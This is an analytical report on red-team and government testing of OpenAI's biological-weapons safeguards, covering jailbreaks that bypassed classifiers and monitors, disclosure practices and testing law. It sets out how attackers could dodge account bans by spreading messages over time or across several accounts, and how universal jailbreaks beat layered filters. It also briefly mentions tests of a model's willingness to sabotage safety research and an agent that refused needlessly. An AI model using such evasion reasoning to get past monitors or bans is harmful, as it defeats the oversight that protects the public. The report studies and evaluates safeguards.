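The 16 experts chose a scoring guide based on one of the weapons pathways in OpenAI's threat model, and tried to get the agent to produce as much of the listed content as possible despite the model's training and early versions of the filters. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and another 69 that seemed safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent had been needlessly cautious. If all 16 high-scoring submissions came from the 110, OpenAI's thresholds excluded about six out of seven of those that its own experts considered unsafe. This could be because the experts submitted anything doubtful, as good testers should, or because OpenAI's thresholds were too high, and the published totals fit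 either explanation.

The 19 biology specialists who attacked GPT-5 through the API spent an average of about eight hours on each of their 46 reports, or about 127 hours for each of the three that OpenAI considered practically useful. The second figure is reassuring if an attacker is no better than these testers and has to start again for each answer. It is less reassuring if one of the useful reports describes a reusable method, because later answers would then take minutes.

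OpenAI also asked people who had doctorates or were studying for them to compare gpt-5-thinking with o3 in conversations that they tried to make harmful. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 53 to 67 percent. In another campaign, testers tried to get the highest scores they could out of one model at a time. The two models' scores were similar, though OpenAI reported that o3 often disclosed slightly more. gpt-5-thinking was therefore probably somewhat safer than o3.

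FAR.AI described its GPT-5 result in stronger terms than OpenAI did. The nonprofit's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reported that its team managed to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before release. OpenAI's system card described a potential attack that got past the monitoring but substantially degraded the answers. It did not mention that FAR.AI considered the bypass complete, and the newsletter did not mention the degraded answers. Both accounts can be true, since a complete bypass can still yield poor answers. FAR.AI did agree that GPT-5's safeguards were stronger than o3's.

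UK AISI found more than these teams did, but it also knew more about the system. An attacker might have the same skill, so it matters how much of UK AISI's success came from skill and how much from that information. OpenAI could have found out by giving one of the other teams the same information, or by publishing the hours UK AISI needed for each attack.

### The experiment with novices

Most of the red-teamers were experts, but the High threshold concerns novices. OpenAI therefore ran an experiment with contractors who had backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two 60-minute quizzes, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. The questions were about effectively producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin.

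On the abrin quiz, people with the agent scored 50.5 percent on average, compared with 44.7 percent for those without it. On the anthrax quiz, the averages were 36.9 percent with the agent and 37.8 percent without it. These averages are uncertain because the groups were small, with between 33 and 48 people each. If the groups are treated as separate, the agent's true effect on the abrin score could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 15.

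OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 14 points on the abrin quiz. It found no evidence of an effect that large, and its figures are fairly good evidence that the effect was smaller. Testing the hypothesis that the effect was at least 0.6 standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. But a moderate benefit remains possible, especially for abrin.

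OpenAI used this result to argue that users are unlikely to assemble something dangerous from many answers that are harmless on their own. An hour-long quiz is a poor test of that, because the attacker in OpenAI's threat model works for weeks or months, combines information across sessions and learns from failure. The contractors had no time to do any of this. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that the protected agent did not immediately give an inexperienced user much more than a search engine would.

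UK AISI found a larger benefit when it asked people without scientific training to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). UK AISI did not name the models, and its task differed from OpenAI's quizzes, so the two results do not contradict each other. They do suggest that it matters a great deal whether the safeguards work.

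### Would an attacker trigger a ban?

OpenAI argued that an attacker would probably lose access before perfecting a jailbreak, because even UK AISI's experts triggered many flags while developing their late attacks.

This argument can be tested with a figure from Gray Swan's campaign, in which the system blocked people trying to jailbreak GPT-5 once every four messages on average. If each message has a 25 percent chance of causing a block, the chance of sending 20 messages without one is 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3 percent. Developing a new jailbreak usually takes far more than 20 messages, so nearly everyone who tried would trigger at least one block.

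Blocking a message does not ban the account, however, and OpenAI has not said how many flags it takes to ban one or how long the review takes. If a ban followed immediately after the third block, an attacker would have about a 9 percent chance of keeping the account after sending 20 messages, and about a 0.1 percent chance after sending 40. If reviewers needed two days to act on the third block, the attacker could send many more messages in the meantime.

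The calculation also assumes that every attempt carries the same independent risk of getting caught. Real attackers learn to avoid the requests that get them caught, and some learn this much better than others. The average for a large group of volunteers can hide a few very careful people, and the result changes quickly as the risk per message falls.

| Average number of messages per block | Chance of no block in 20 messages | Chance of no block in 100 messages |
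|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | Almost zero |
| 10 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 50 | 67% | 13% |

OpenAI did not publish how many flags UK AISI triggered or how they were spread over time. A hundred flags in one afternoon would be hard to miss, but the same number over two months might be mistaken for a biology student's legitimate use.

Attackers can also use more than one account. Someone who sends 20 messages can expect five blocks whether they use one account or send two messages from each of ten, but with ten accounts, on average more than half will have no blocks. OpenAI's threat model lists the use of multiple accounts among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit, and the company looks for banned users who return. It may also require API developers to provide identity or payment information before they can use the GPT-5 thinking models, which makes new accounts harder to create. OpenAI has published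 no test of how well it links accounts that belong to the same person.

Even a perfect system of bans would mainly catch people while they were developing a jailbreak, because the monitor would not flag the use of a finished jailbreak that evades it. An attacker who lost one account while perfecting a jailbreak could then use it from another account. The attacker could also do some of the early work on a model that nobody monitors, or copy a jailbreak that someone else has perfected. OpenAI's best defense is to study the conversations of people it bans and fix the weakness they were close to finding. It also scans conversations separately for signs of misuse, which may catch something the monitor missed.

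OpenAI had switched bans off for UK AISI, but it tested them on other red-teamers. For two days, it sent their traffic through its normal enforcement process, which put every active red-teamer in the queue for high-risk human review. OpenAI's staff then reviewed and banned the accounts.

This result is useful because the system found everyone it should have found. But the test was easy, because the red-teamers were sending dangerous requests all day and had no reason to hide or spread their work over several accounts. OpenAI did not report how many red-teamers there were, how long each ban took, or how much dangerous information they obtained first. OpenAI claims it will respond before misuse leads to severe harm, so the delay matters as much as the detection. In a harder test, experienced red-teamers would try to avoid a ban for a month while pursuing a realistic goal, and the reviewers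 would not know about the test.

### What happened with real users

Some evidence from real users emerged a year later in a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Pearl (2026) summarized in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. The investigation covered users who had asked ChatGPT for help with bioweapons or poisons in the summer of 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most requests concerned poisons, and that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

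The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reported further claims from the same investigation. Employees said even high school biology students could follow some of the instructions, and they kept finding problematic GPT-5 answers after its release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because frequent refusals would hinder health researchers. The Journal also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that fall.

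If these accounts are right, OpenAI detected misuse and acted on it, as the enforcement claim requires. They also suggest that dangerous answers reached ordinary users, who presumably had none of UK AISI's special access. But neither summary identifies which model gave each answer. OpenAI said its two biological filters covered ChatGPT agent and the GPT-5 thinking models, and many ChatGPT users at the time used other models. The topical classifier also might not count a question about a chemical poison as biology, and so would not send it to the monitor. The reports are therefore stronger evidence of gaps in ChatGPT as a whole than of failures in these two filters.

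They also show a practical limit on how strict the safeguards could be. OpenAI wrote in its system cards that it leaned toward refusing too much. If executives were also asking for fewer refusals, staff had to balance the two, and the best balance for health researchers differs from the best one for preventing someone from building a biological weapon.

### UK AISI's verdict

UK AISI was in the best position to judge the safeguards because it had attacked them for about three months and watched them change. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full system's safeguards were "substantially strengthened" during the work. UK AISI did not publish this view itself. In a short post the same day, it confirmed that it had received in-depth access and referred readers to the companies' accounts.

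The verdict compares the safeguards in August with those in May. It is credible, because UK AISI publicly approved of the collaboration and would probably have objected if OpenAI had misrepresented it. But safeguards can become much stronger and still not be strong enough. OpenAI was responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and it did not claim that UK AISI had endorsed either launch.

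UK AISI later reported in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. The biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were therefore not unusual in being breakable, and a developer that waited for safeguards UK AISI could not break would not have released any of these systems.

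The same report describes considerable progress. UK AISI measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a vulnerability that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. UK AISI expected novices to need far longer. It attributed such progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

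UK AISI did not name either system, so the 40-fold increase does not measure OpenAI's work between May and August. It also compares only two systems, and one lucky or unlucky tester could change the result considerably. UK AISI added that the test may not reflect the real risk, because it measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

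Not every system improved. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent models, and even in well-defended areas some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. UK AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. That makes OpenAI's months of repairs more significant, but it also means a good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for the next. The following April, UK AISI found a universal cyber jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours.

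Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a novice but a small one for a capable team, which might need weeks or months to carry out the rest of a weapons project. Once the team has a jailbreak, the public's protection depends on how soon the developer notices and blocks it. If that takes a day, the team has to find a new jailbreak almost every day, but if it takes two months, one may be enough. OpenAI could have made its standard for launch much clearer by setting targets in advance for the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak and the days it would survive in use, and then asking UK AISI to measure the hours.

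## Reporting the results: what was published and what was withheld

Every published figure about the government tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and every published judgment of the safeguards, comes from OpenAI. The two institutes confirmed that the work took place and referred readers to OpenAI's account.

### Who published what

The official record consists of five documents.

| Document (2025) | Author | Figures on the government tests | Judgment |
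|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent system card, July 17 | OpenAI | Four rounds, seven universal attacks | Safeguards sufficient for release |
| GPT-5 system card, August 7 | OpenAI | One jailbreak past every layer, "multiple" past the model's refusals | Safeguards sufficient for release |
| Account of the work with both institutes, September 12 | OpenAI | More than a dozen reports; for the separate security test, two flaws, a success rate of about 50% and a one-day fix | Safeguards "substantially strengthened", given as UK AISI's view |
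| Short post, September 12 | UK AISI | None | None on the safeguards |
| Notice, September 25 | NIST | None | CAISI's work led to security improvements |

NIST came closest to an independent judgment when it credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", but it did not name any product or flaw. The AI Security Institute called the collaboration successful, but this was a comment on the working relationship.

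OpenAI also published little about the government tests, with only about 200 words in each system card. The GPT-5 card is much more specific about other outside testers. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting on their own, had three weeks with the model. The card gives METR's four conclusions and its main measurement with a confidence interval. It also includes METR's warning that, if the tests had revealed a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed when METR got access. METR also published a full report. Nothing comparable exists for either institute's work on GPT-5's biological safeguards.

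Neither institute had published a list of what it was given, so journalists had little besides the companies' posts to work from, and some details changed in their coverage. CyberScoop reported in September that the companies had given government researchers access to training data, which is not on OpenAI's list of what it gave UK AISI. It also described the test models as "stripped of any guardrails", while OpenAI had written that it removed "certain guardrails".

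### What the record leaves out

OpenAI did not rate the severity of the flaws. Even a four-step scale from low to critical would show whether UK AISI's reports mostly concerned minor settings or ways to get a complete weapons protocol. Readers also can't match the reports to the findings, because the seven universal attacks may account for seven of the "more than a dozen" reports, or one report may have covered several attacks.

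The published results also omit how many hours UK AISI and CAISI spent testing. Seven attacks found in 100 hours would suggest much weaker safeguards than seven found in 3,000.

OpenAI also left out the repair date and retest result for each biological flaw, and it attributed no biological findings to CAISI alone.

The largest omission is the internal Safeguards Report for each product, which the system cards only summarize. OpenAI said that the full versions contain details unsuitable for publication, "such as information potentially useful to attackers". That is a good reason to withhold some pages, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest OpenAI could have released. The list of material that OpenAI gave UK AISI does not include the reports either, so possibly nobody outside the company has compared the summaries with the originals.

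### Conflicting totals for the hours of testing

OpenAI did publish a total for its red-teaming of GPT-5, but the figure and its meaning vary from one document to another.

| Where the figure appears | Hours | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 launch post, August 7, 2025 | 5,000 | Red-teaming "with partners like the CAISI and UK AISI", in a passage on biological safeguards |
| GPT-5 system card, as CyberScoop quoted it days later | More than 9,000 | All red-teaming topics, with over 400 outside testers |
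| OpenAI's account of September 12, 2025 | More than 5,000 | Biological safeguards only, in addition to UK AISI's work |
| GPT-5 system card, current version | More than 5,000 | All red-teaming topics, with over 400 outside testers |

CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) gives the figure as 9,000, in a direct quotation that otherwise matches the current card. OpenAI has edited the card since launch. It dated a section it added in April 2026, but the sentence about hours has no note of a change. OpenAI most likely revised the number, though CyberScoop may have copied it wrongly.

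Most of the figures would be consistent if testers had spent 9,000 hours in total, including 5,000 on biology. The current card would then be wrong, because it gives 5,000 hours as the total for all topics, including violent attack planning and prompt injection. Alternatively, 5,000 may be the correct total, and OpenAI may have mislabeled it as biological in September. A writer could have confused the "three different safeguards testing campaigns" in the September account with the card's three groups of red-teaming, which cover all topics.

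The card also describes three campaigns specifically about biological weapons, and these may be the ones OpenAI meant. It gives hours only for the API campaign, which took about 380. If OpenAI did mean these three, the other two took more than 4,600 hours, or over two years of full-time work for one person. A large group of testers could have done this, but OpenAI did not publish how many people worked on those two campaigns.

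It is also unclear whether any of these totals include the government testers' hours. The wording in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) suggests that they do, but in September the company presented its 5,000 hours as separate from UK AISI's work. The totals therefore can't be used to estimate how long UK AISI or CAISI spent testing, and it is questionable to cite 5,000 hours for the biological safeguards alone.

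Published verdicts on GPT-5's general safety also conflicted. Microsoft's red team found that it had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. Within five days of the launch, the security company SPLX had run more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the default version and scored it 2.4 percent for security. SPLX's co-founder suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft had used a narrow set of tests, and OpenAI replied by naming an academic jailbreak benchmark it had used. Neither verdict was specifically about biological safeguards, but the dispute shows that readers can learn little from a verdict without knowing the method behind it.

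### The argument over secrecy

The best reason to withhold results is that a working jailbreak is useful to anyone who reads about it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, compares publishing everything about such a test to handing the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook", and warns that readers may infer a method from details that look harmless. A description of which filter failed, and on what kind of text, could save an attacker weeks of guessing. Publishing the test questions could also make the test useless, because developers might train later models on them.

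Companies may also share less if they expect publicity. UK AISI attacked unfinished prototypes, which are bound to have flaws. If government reports included every early failure, OpenAI would have a reason to wait and share only a finished product, which is harder to fix. Testers also have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing requires privacy for both sides and that current methods protect evaluators' information especially poorly. For a government biosecurity team, that information might include what it knows about real threats.

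These are good arguments for withholding methods, prompts and detailed designs, but much weaker ones for withholding the number of flaws, repair dates and retest results. OpenAI has already published some such facts, including the repair time for CAISI's security test. It even disclosed on launch day that the GPT-5 jailbreak was unpatched. That was more useful to an attacker than the date of a completed repair would have been, because it showed that there was still a flaw to find.

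The timing of publication matters. If a retest fails while the product is in use, attackers who read about the failure learn that the old method may still work. Reporting that a system was broken very quickly could also attract people to it. The testers can avoid both problems by publishing once the repair holds, or after a fixed delay if it does not. By December 2026, more than a year after both launches, the repair dates from the summer of 2025 seem unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

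Evaluators also have options between full publication and silence. The Canadian institute proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as other governments, and for the developer. Even where evaluators must hide a jailbreak, it recommends that they publish metadata or a general description of the test. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, similarly argues that the US and UK institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network of AI safety institutes, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

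The institutes have since moved toward this position. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian proposal as a case for "maximum transparency" with selective disclosure, in which evaluators withhold dangerous biological data and jailbreak methods. By that later advice, the 2025 record rightly omits the attacks but contains too little detail about the tests.

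Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the existence of jailbreaks made public when doing so is safe. They also want developers to publish the rubric they use to grade severity, because developers currently grade flaws in their own models by standards outsiders can't see. A public rubric would have let OpenAI report how serious UK AISI's findings were without describing any attack.

### The joint report on o1

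Both institutes had published more about o1, an earlier OpenAI model. In December 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), they published their own test results 13 days after OpenAI released o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarized the findings, and a technical report of more than 30 pages accompanied it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The report identifies the models, sets out the testing process in five steps and describes the tools the model could use. In one test, US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges. It solved 45 percent of them at least once, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models. The institutes published the number of challenges and the formula for their error bars, so readers can calculate that o1's score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which makes its 10-point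 lead less impressive than it looks. Readers can't do the same calculation for the figure OpenAI published on CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent.

Readers can also catch mistakes by comparing the two documents. According to the summary, o1 solved 36 percent of UK AISI's "apprentice"-level hacking tasks, and the best comparison model solved 46 percent. The technical report gives 46 percent for both.

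Biology was more sensitive even then. US AISI reported that o1 did about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice questions about biological research, and that it did better when it could use specialist software. UK AISI ran its own biological tests but did not publish the findings. It was therefore following its existing practice when it did not disclose the details of its 2025 work, whereas the American institute had become less open about its biological tests of OpenAI's models.

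The o1 test measured capabilities, and a capability score is safer to publish than a way around a filter. The version the institutes tested lacked some of the released product's safeguards, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was safe to release. They gave no dates for their access, describing it only as a "limited period". The o1 report would therefore not have been a complete model for reporting the 2025 tests, but the institutes could have followed its example by publishing the versions they tested, the number of attempts, the uncertainty and the limitations under their own names. They did not explain in their 2025 posts why they left the reporting to the companies.

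### SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra

A closer comparison is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on December 2, 2026, which covers both the model's biological capabilities and its safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit, had helped OpenAI develop its biological threat model.

SecureBio received access on October 26 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30. It received updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model. It also listed the versions it tested: one with the biological classifiers switched off, another with no biological safeguards, and others with the full safeguards planned for release.

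The most important finding was a weakness in the model's own refusals. One benchmark tests whether an AI agent will help evade the screening of DNA orders, and how well. With the classifiers off, earlier prerelease OpenAI models had refused every request on this benchmark, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every request. If it arrived with the other updated configurations on November 6, OpenAI fixed the problem within a week. The versions with full safeguards blocked every request throughout.

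In a few paragraphs, SecureBio disclosed which layer failed, how badly, whether another layer compensated, roughly how long the repair took and whether the original tester checked the fix, all without publishing a usable method. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio likewise gave its exact dates of access, April 2 to 9, 2026, and stated that biological filtering on the API was off.

SecureBio's result was easier to publish than UK AISI's would have been. SecureBio ran a fixed set of requests and counted refusals, while UK AISI searched for new attacks. The weakness SecureBio found was also behind filters that still worked, so revealing it was less risky than describing a jailbreak that got past every layer. UK AISI could still have reported its access dates, repair times and retest results in the same form.

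SecureBio's experience also suggests that testers can publish bad news about a company's model without losing the company's cooperation. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* disclosed that this OpenAI model refused only 66 percent of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refused over 90 percent. OpenAI still gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. One nonprofit's experience with one company is limited evidence, though, and criticism from a government might worry OpenAI more.

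SecureBio's published rules let developers read a report before publication and point out confidential business information. Developers may not remove a result because it makes them look bad. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. Neither institute has published a comparable rule for its work with OpenAI. Such a rule would be especially useful for biological tests, where some redaction is unavoidable.

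### What to look for in a disclosure

Readers of a future report on a safeguard test can ask:

- Did the testers publish the findings and the verdict themselves, and could the developer veto anything?
- When did they have access, to which versions, and with which safeguards switched off?
- How many hours or attempts did the testers need, including the attempts that failed?
- What counted as a successful attack, and how serious was each one?
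- When did the developer repair each flaw, and did the original testers try to break the repaired version before release?
- What did the authors withhold, and would it change the conclusion?

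## Keeping government testing going on voluntary terms

Governments kept testing OpenAI's models after September 2025, and OpenAI still took part voluntarily. But UK AISI's published work on those models shifted from biology to cyberattacks. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until US officials had reviewed them.

### Continuing work or one-off tests

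OpenAI argues that a continuing collaboration yields more than one-off tests before each launch. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it makes a similar argument about its private testers, writing that red teams it has worked with over many launches already know its policies and models, and that many of them build up attack techniques over the years.

The 2025 work fits this argument. UK AISI learned how the two filters worked while attacking ChatGPT agent, and the same filters then protected GPT-5. UK AISI was the only outside team known to have gotten good answers past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. It could also attack the repaired safeguards, whereas a team that leaves after a week may never learn whether its findings led to a lasting fix.

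But UK AISI also had more time than the other teams and could read the monitor's reasoning, so continuity may not explain its results. FAR.AI also tested both products but found no jailbreak that got high-quality answers past every layer, so returning to test a second product was evidently not enough by itself.

Short tests have also found serious flaws, such as UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and the missing refusals that SecureBio noticed in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But both teams already had experience with OpenAI's models, so these cases are weak evidence of what newcomers would find in a short test.

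OpenAI could measure the value of continuity by giving a new team the same access and hours as UK AISI. The new team might find fewer but different attacks, which would be a reason to use both new and returning teams.

The tests of GPT-5.6 can support either side. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, so a single test would have missed the later ones. But UK AISI was still finding them after several rounds of repair, so it is less clear how much harder the continuing work made the next one to find.

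Regular testing also lets testers compare results across models. UK AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It completed the attack in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. In some other tests, UK AISI could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of the older models, and OpenAI advised caution about comparisons that relied on that reasoning. Results are harder to compare when testers' access changes between models.

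After months of helping a developer improve its safeguards, testers may find it harder to call them inadequate, and they may come to share the developer's assumptions about how an attacker behaves. Nothing published suggests that this happened to UK AISI, which kept reporting successful attacks. But testers are under more pressure to be lenient when they need the developer's consent to test the next model.

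### Biological safeguards since GPT-5

Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI appears to have published results from pre-launch tests by UK AISI of a later OpenAI model's biological safeguards. The results that OpenAI attributed to UK AISI in the GPT-5.5 system card concerned cyberattacks. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI tested cyber capabilities, the model's willingness to sabotage safety research, and how easily a monitor could follow what the model was doing. UK AISI also attacked the model's safeguards, but every resulting jailbreak that OpenAI reported was in the cyber domain. OpenAI did not say whether UK AISI had also attacked the biological safeguards.

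UK AISI's website lists posts up to late October 2026, and none after September 2025 has a title about the biological safeguards of an OpenAI model. UK AISI may still have tested such safeguards and withheld the findings, as it did with its biological tests of o1 in 2024.

UK AISI may have moved toward cybersecurity because the danger there was growing faster. GPT-6 Astra, whose system card dates from September 2026, was the first model to reach the cybersecurity level OpenAI calls Critical, one step above High. UK AISI still works on biology, and on October 26 it published a study of whether filtering the training data of open protein models makes them safer, and another of whether coding agents can rebuild restricted biological tools from limited information.

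Still, the 2025 tests are becoming less informative about OpenAI's current products, because OpenAI has changed the safeguards. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. If the classifiers find signs that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it. An attack from 2025 might fail against this system, but new parts can also introduce new faults, as UK AISI found when it examined ChatGPT agent's configuration.

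The models' own training has changed too, and the results have not always improved. On OpenAI's most severe biological prompts, GPT-5.5 gave a safe response 95.8 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 99.8 percent. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests and exclude the filters, and they do not measure how the models would respond to a new attack by a skilled team.

Private testers have filled part of the gap. Four organizations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, using separate scoring guides for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI gave them access to the monitor's chain of thought and reported that it had addressed all their findings before launch. Private groups can therefore have much the same access as UK AISI had in 2025, but they may lack information that governments hold about real threats. In 2024, UK AISI cited that information as a reason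 for state bodies to run their own evaluations.

CAISI has also continued to work on biology. The GPT-5.5 system card includes a CAISI evaluation of biological capabilities, but testing capabilities does not replace testing the safeguards by attacking them.

### Advice without a veto

The testers could tell OpenAI that a safeguard was weak, but they could not delay a release. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a known jailbreak unpatched, GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could verify the final safeguards, and GPT-5.6 even though UK AISI expected more jailbreaks.

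OpenAI may have been right to go ahead each time, since waiting for unbreakable safeguards would have stopped every release. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and it would have lost money by waiting.

Voluntary access has advantages, such as the depth of what OpenAI showed UK AISI. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to write one that makes engineers explain an unfinished filter candidly every week. A company that expects a penalty might send lawyers to those meetings instead of engineers.

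Voluntary cooperation can also be fast. After CAISI's security test, OpenAI made a fix in one day without a regulator ordering it. An agreement is easier to change than a statute when the technology changes. OpenAI may also have been more willing to show UK AISI its prototypes because a bad result could not block the product.

These are good arguments for cooperation, but cooperation could continue under a law that guarantees some access and leaves the company free to give more.

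The argument for legal powers to require testing is strongest for companies that don't want to be tested. When testing is voluntary, a company can decide which models the government sees, how early, and which dangers the testers may study. A company that has put little effort into its safeguards has more reason to avoid testing, so voluntary testing may miss the weakest safeguards. Companies that cooperate may also lose time to competitors that don't.

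A right to delay a release would not solve every problem testers have raised. METR warned that it got access to GPT-5 too late, but it was concerned about dangers that could arise during the model's development, so it would have needed earlier access.

Legal powers could take several forms, with very different effects on the cases described so far.

| Legal rule | What it would have changed | Main difficulty |
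|---|---|---|
| Developers must give testers access | Little for OpenAI in 2025, which gave it anyway; more for companies that refuse | A company may give only the minimum |
| Original testers must check serious repairs before release | A retest of GPT-5's jailbreak and a working test version of GPT-5.5 | Delays, and disputes over which flaws are serious |
| Government may block a release | The final decision on every launch | Someone must define "strong enough", and political motives may influence the decision |

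The second rule would have dealt with the clearest failures with the least burden. It would not have required the institutes to decide whether a product was safe enough for the public, which neither claimed to do in 2025. But it would have done nothing about attacks the testers had not yet found.

### What OpenAI and lawmakers propose

OpenAI itself now supports some legal requirements. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) set out the company's position in July. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that democratic governments, "not solely" the laboratories, should make the critical decisions about frontier safety. He wanted the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and to strengthen CAISI to do so. Companies would have to undergo independent audits, report incidents, meet strong security standards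 and protect whistleblowers.

He did not say whether CAISI should be able to delay a release. He wrote that Congress should consider carefully what part the agency should play "at the center of testing". OpenAI could therefore support compulsory testing and still keep the final decision about each launch.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the plan, because a single national tester would spare it from answering to many. Lehane opposed a patchwork of state laws and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. The argument may still be right, since few states could assemble a team of biosecurity specialists and skilled attackers, and it would be even harder to assemble one with access to classified information.

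States have acted first, with California, New York and Illinois passing or advancing laws on frontier safety. According to Lehane, California's law provides the core rules on disclosure, New York took a similar approach, and Illinois added independent verification of important disclosures. An auditor who verifies a company's disclosures does a different job from a red team that looks for flaws the company has missed.

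One of several proposals in Congress, a bill that the House science committee advanced in summer 2026, would establish CAISI in law, making it harder for a later administration to abolish. Lehane also welcomed a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as a productive step with many provisions worth supporting.

A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is stricter. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The ban on deployment makes the bill closer to the first rule in the table than to the third.

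In the summer of 2026, the British government was considering a similar change, a legal requirement for testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Such a law could make access to the British market conditional on testing, but it might not help much if the US government told an American company to keep its model in the United States.

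### CAISI's new agreements

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced voluntary agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for joint research and government evaluations before and after release. They build on the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

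By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, unreleased models. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This could improve biological tests by letting testers use secret information about real threats, but it could also leave the public even less to read.

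NIST described the aim as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can therefore recommend a fix to any of the five companies but cannot require one. The wider coverage still reduces one weakness of the 2025 arrangement, because a company that gives CAISI time to test is now less likely to fall behind a rival that does not.

On the same day, UK AISI announced its own collaboration with Microsoft, which includes tests of safeguards and high-risk capabilities. At that point, the two governments still seemed to be building up their testing side by side.

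### The White House and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the US government influenced a model release without a new law. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on June 26, disclosed that OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI had made the models broadly available by July 9, when it published the full system card.

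AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) described this as part of unprecedented government vetting of AI products for cybersecurity risks. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model.

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and organizations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the administration did not provide approvals for private companies' releases. That statement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement, unless the official meant that the government had no formal approval power.

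The episode is some evidence that a government can have leverage even when testing is voluntary. Companies that depend on the government in many other ways take a White House request seriously. The private red teams had started on June 3, so the preview extended their time before broad release from 23 days to 36. OpenAI said it would continue testing during the preview.

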